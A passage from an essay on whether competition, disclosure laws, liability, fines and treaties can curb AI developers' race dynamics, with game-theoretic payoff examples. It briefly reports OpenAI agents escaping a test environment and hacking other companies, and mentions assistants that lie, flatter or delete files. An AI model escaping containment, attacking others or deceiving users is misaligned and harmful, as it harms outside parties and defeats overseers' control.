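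Rinehart concedes that xAI, Musk's company, was "a different story altogether". xAI faced much the same competition, so competition alone can't explain why the other companies improved. Their engineers may have cared more or had better tools.

The argument is most convincing for faults that customers notice. Someone whose AI assistant lies to them or deletes their files can switch to a rival, so companies that fix such faults win business. Dafoe counts this kind of safety as performance. The argument is less convincing for flattery, which many users enjoy, and least convincing when the victims are not customers or the danger is a rare catastrophe that no customer has experienced. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, where no customer would have seen them misbehave.

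Buyers also can't easily judge a complex AI system before something goes wrong. Rinehart follows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Askell and colleagues object that waiting for failures is a poor strategy if a failure could be irreversible. Rinehart himself says there is no guarantee that people will correct mistakes fast enough to keep pace with more capable models.

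Scores like Petri's can help, but they create the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom found with bonuses, since a company working towards a score may neglect whatever the score leaves out. Jan Leike of Anthropic calls Petri imperfect but extremely useful. If independent auditors also published results on things customers can't see, such as how well a company guards its models against theft, business customers could consider those results, and competition would reward more kinds of safety.

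### Rules for every developer

A law can bind companies that would never sign a pact. Felstead adds that a legal duty to stop at a dangerous threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

American state laws mainly make companies' conduct easier to see. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) explains that California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers since January 2026. From January 2027, New York will also require frameworks, as well as reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

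Disclosure lets companies check on one another without an agreement. Protecting whistleblowers reduces the pressure on an engineer whose manager might fire her for insisting on a test. But these measures do little to reduce pressure from investors who want a faster launch.

The penalties vary widely. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported that since August the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Anthropic could owe about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. A fine changes behaviour only if it exceeds what a company expects to gain by being careless, and outsiders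 rarely know how much that is. Because New York's fine is so small relative to revenue like Anthropic's, its law may work more by embarrassing companies than by fining them.

As of early December 2026, none of the three major federal proposals was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

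Liability makes accidents more expensive for the developer, but only up to what it can pay. A company worth $1 trillion that runs a 1 percent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage creates an expected loss of $100 billion, but can expect to pay at most $10 billion. Requiring approval before release applies before any damage occurs, and it also reduces what a company gains by hurrying, as do limits on the rate of progress. Investors have less reason to demand speed that a company can't legally use, so these rules could reduce the distortion of its objective as well as solve a collective-action problem.

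Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in June for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of protecting its own dominance. A large company can afford a test more easily than a small one. New York's law limits this problem by applying only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

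Governments could also make computing power more expensive for everybody. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, when developers are identical, this improves safety only if the difficulty of making systems safe rises fast enough as they become more capable. Otherwise, developers respond to the higher price by cutting safety so much that a disaster becomes more likely.

### When the government is racing too

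A fine works only if a government is willing to impose it. Suppose the government is under the same pressure as the two actors in the care example. It would then value one actor's care at 5(1 − λ) to each of them, and would impose the fine only if the total, 10(1 − λ), exceeded the cost of 4, which requires λ to be below 0.6. The actors would agree to a pact under the same condition, so this government would reject the fine exactly when they would reject the pact. A government that also counted harm to the public would still impose the fine under more pressure than this.

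Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that it was "a blessing" to see AI labs overtake one another every week. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that he was talking about competition policy, not safety. Still, someone who welcomes the race for economic reasons has less reason to slow it. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete each other.

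State governments, the European Union and the courts don't all share the US federal government's priorities, so they are useful when the pressure comes from that government. When the California court ruled against one of the government's designations of Anthropic, it removed a source of pressure that no pact among AI companies could have removed. But states and countries also compete for companies, and Askell and colleagues warn that AI developers can generally relocate easily.

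The same two explanations apply to governments. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race. They reply that this view underestimates the danger to the winner, which could lose control of its own AI or provoke a war. They also doubt that winning would let one country dominate the others.

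Suppose these dangers reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Each country then prefers to hold back if the other does, and a treaty needs only enough verification to reassure both. If the dangers also reduce the payoff for racing when both race to below 0, each country should hold back whatever the other does. A government that still raced would be misjudging its own country's interests, and good evidence of the danger might change its mind without a treaty.
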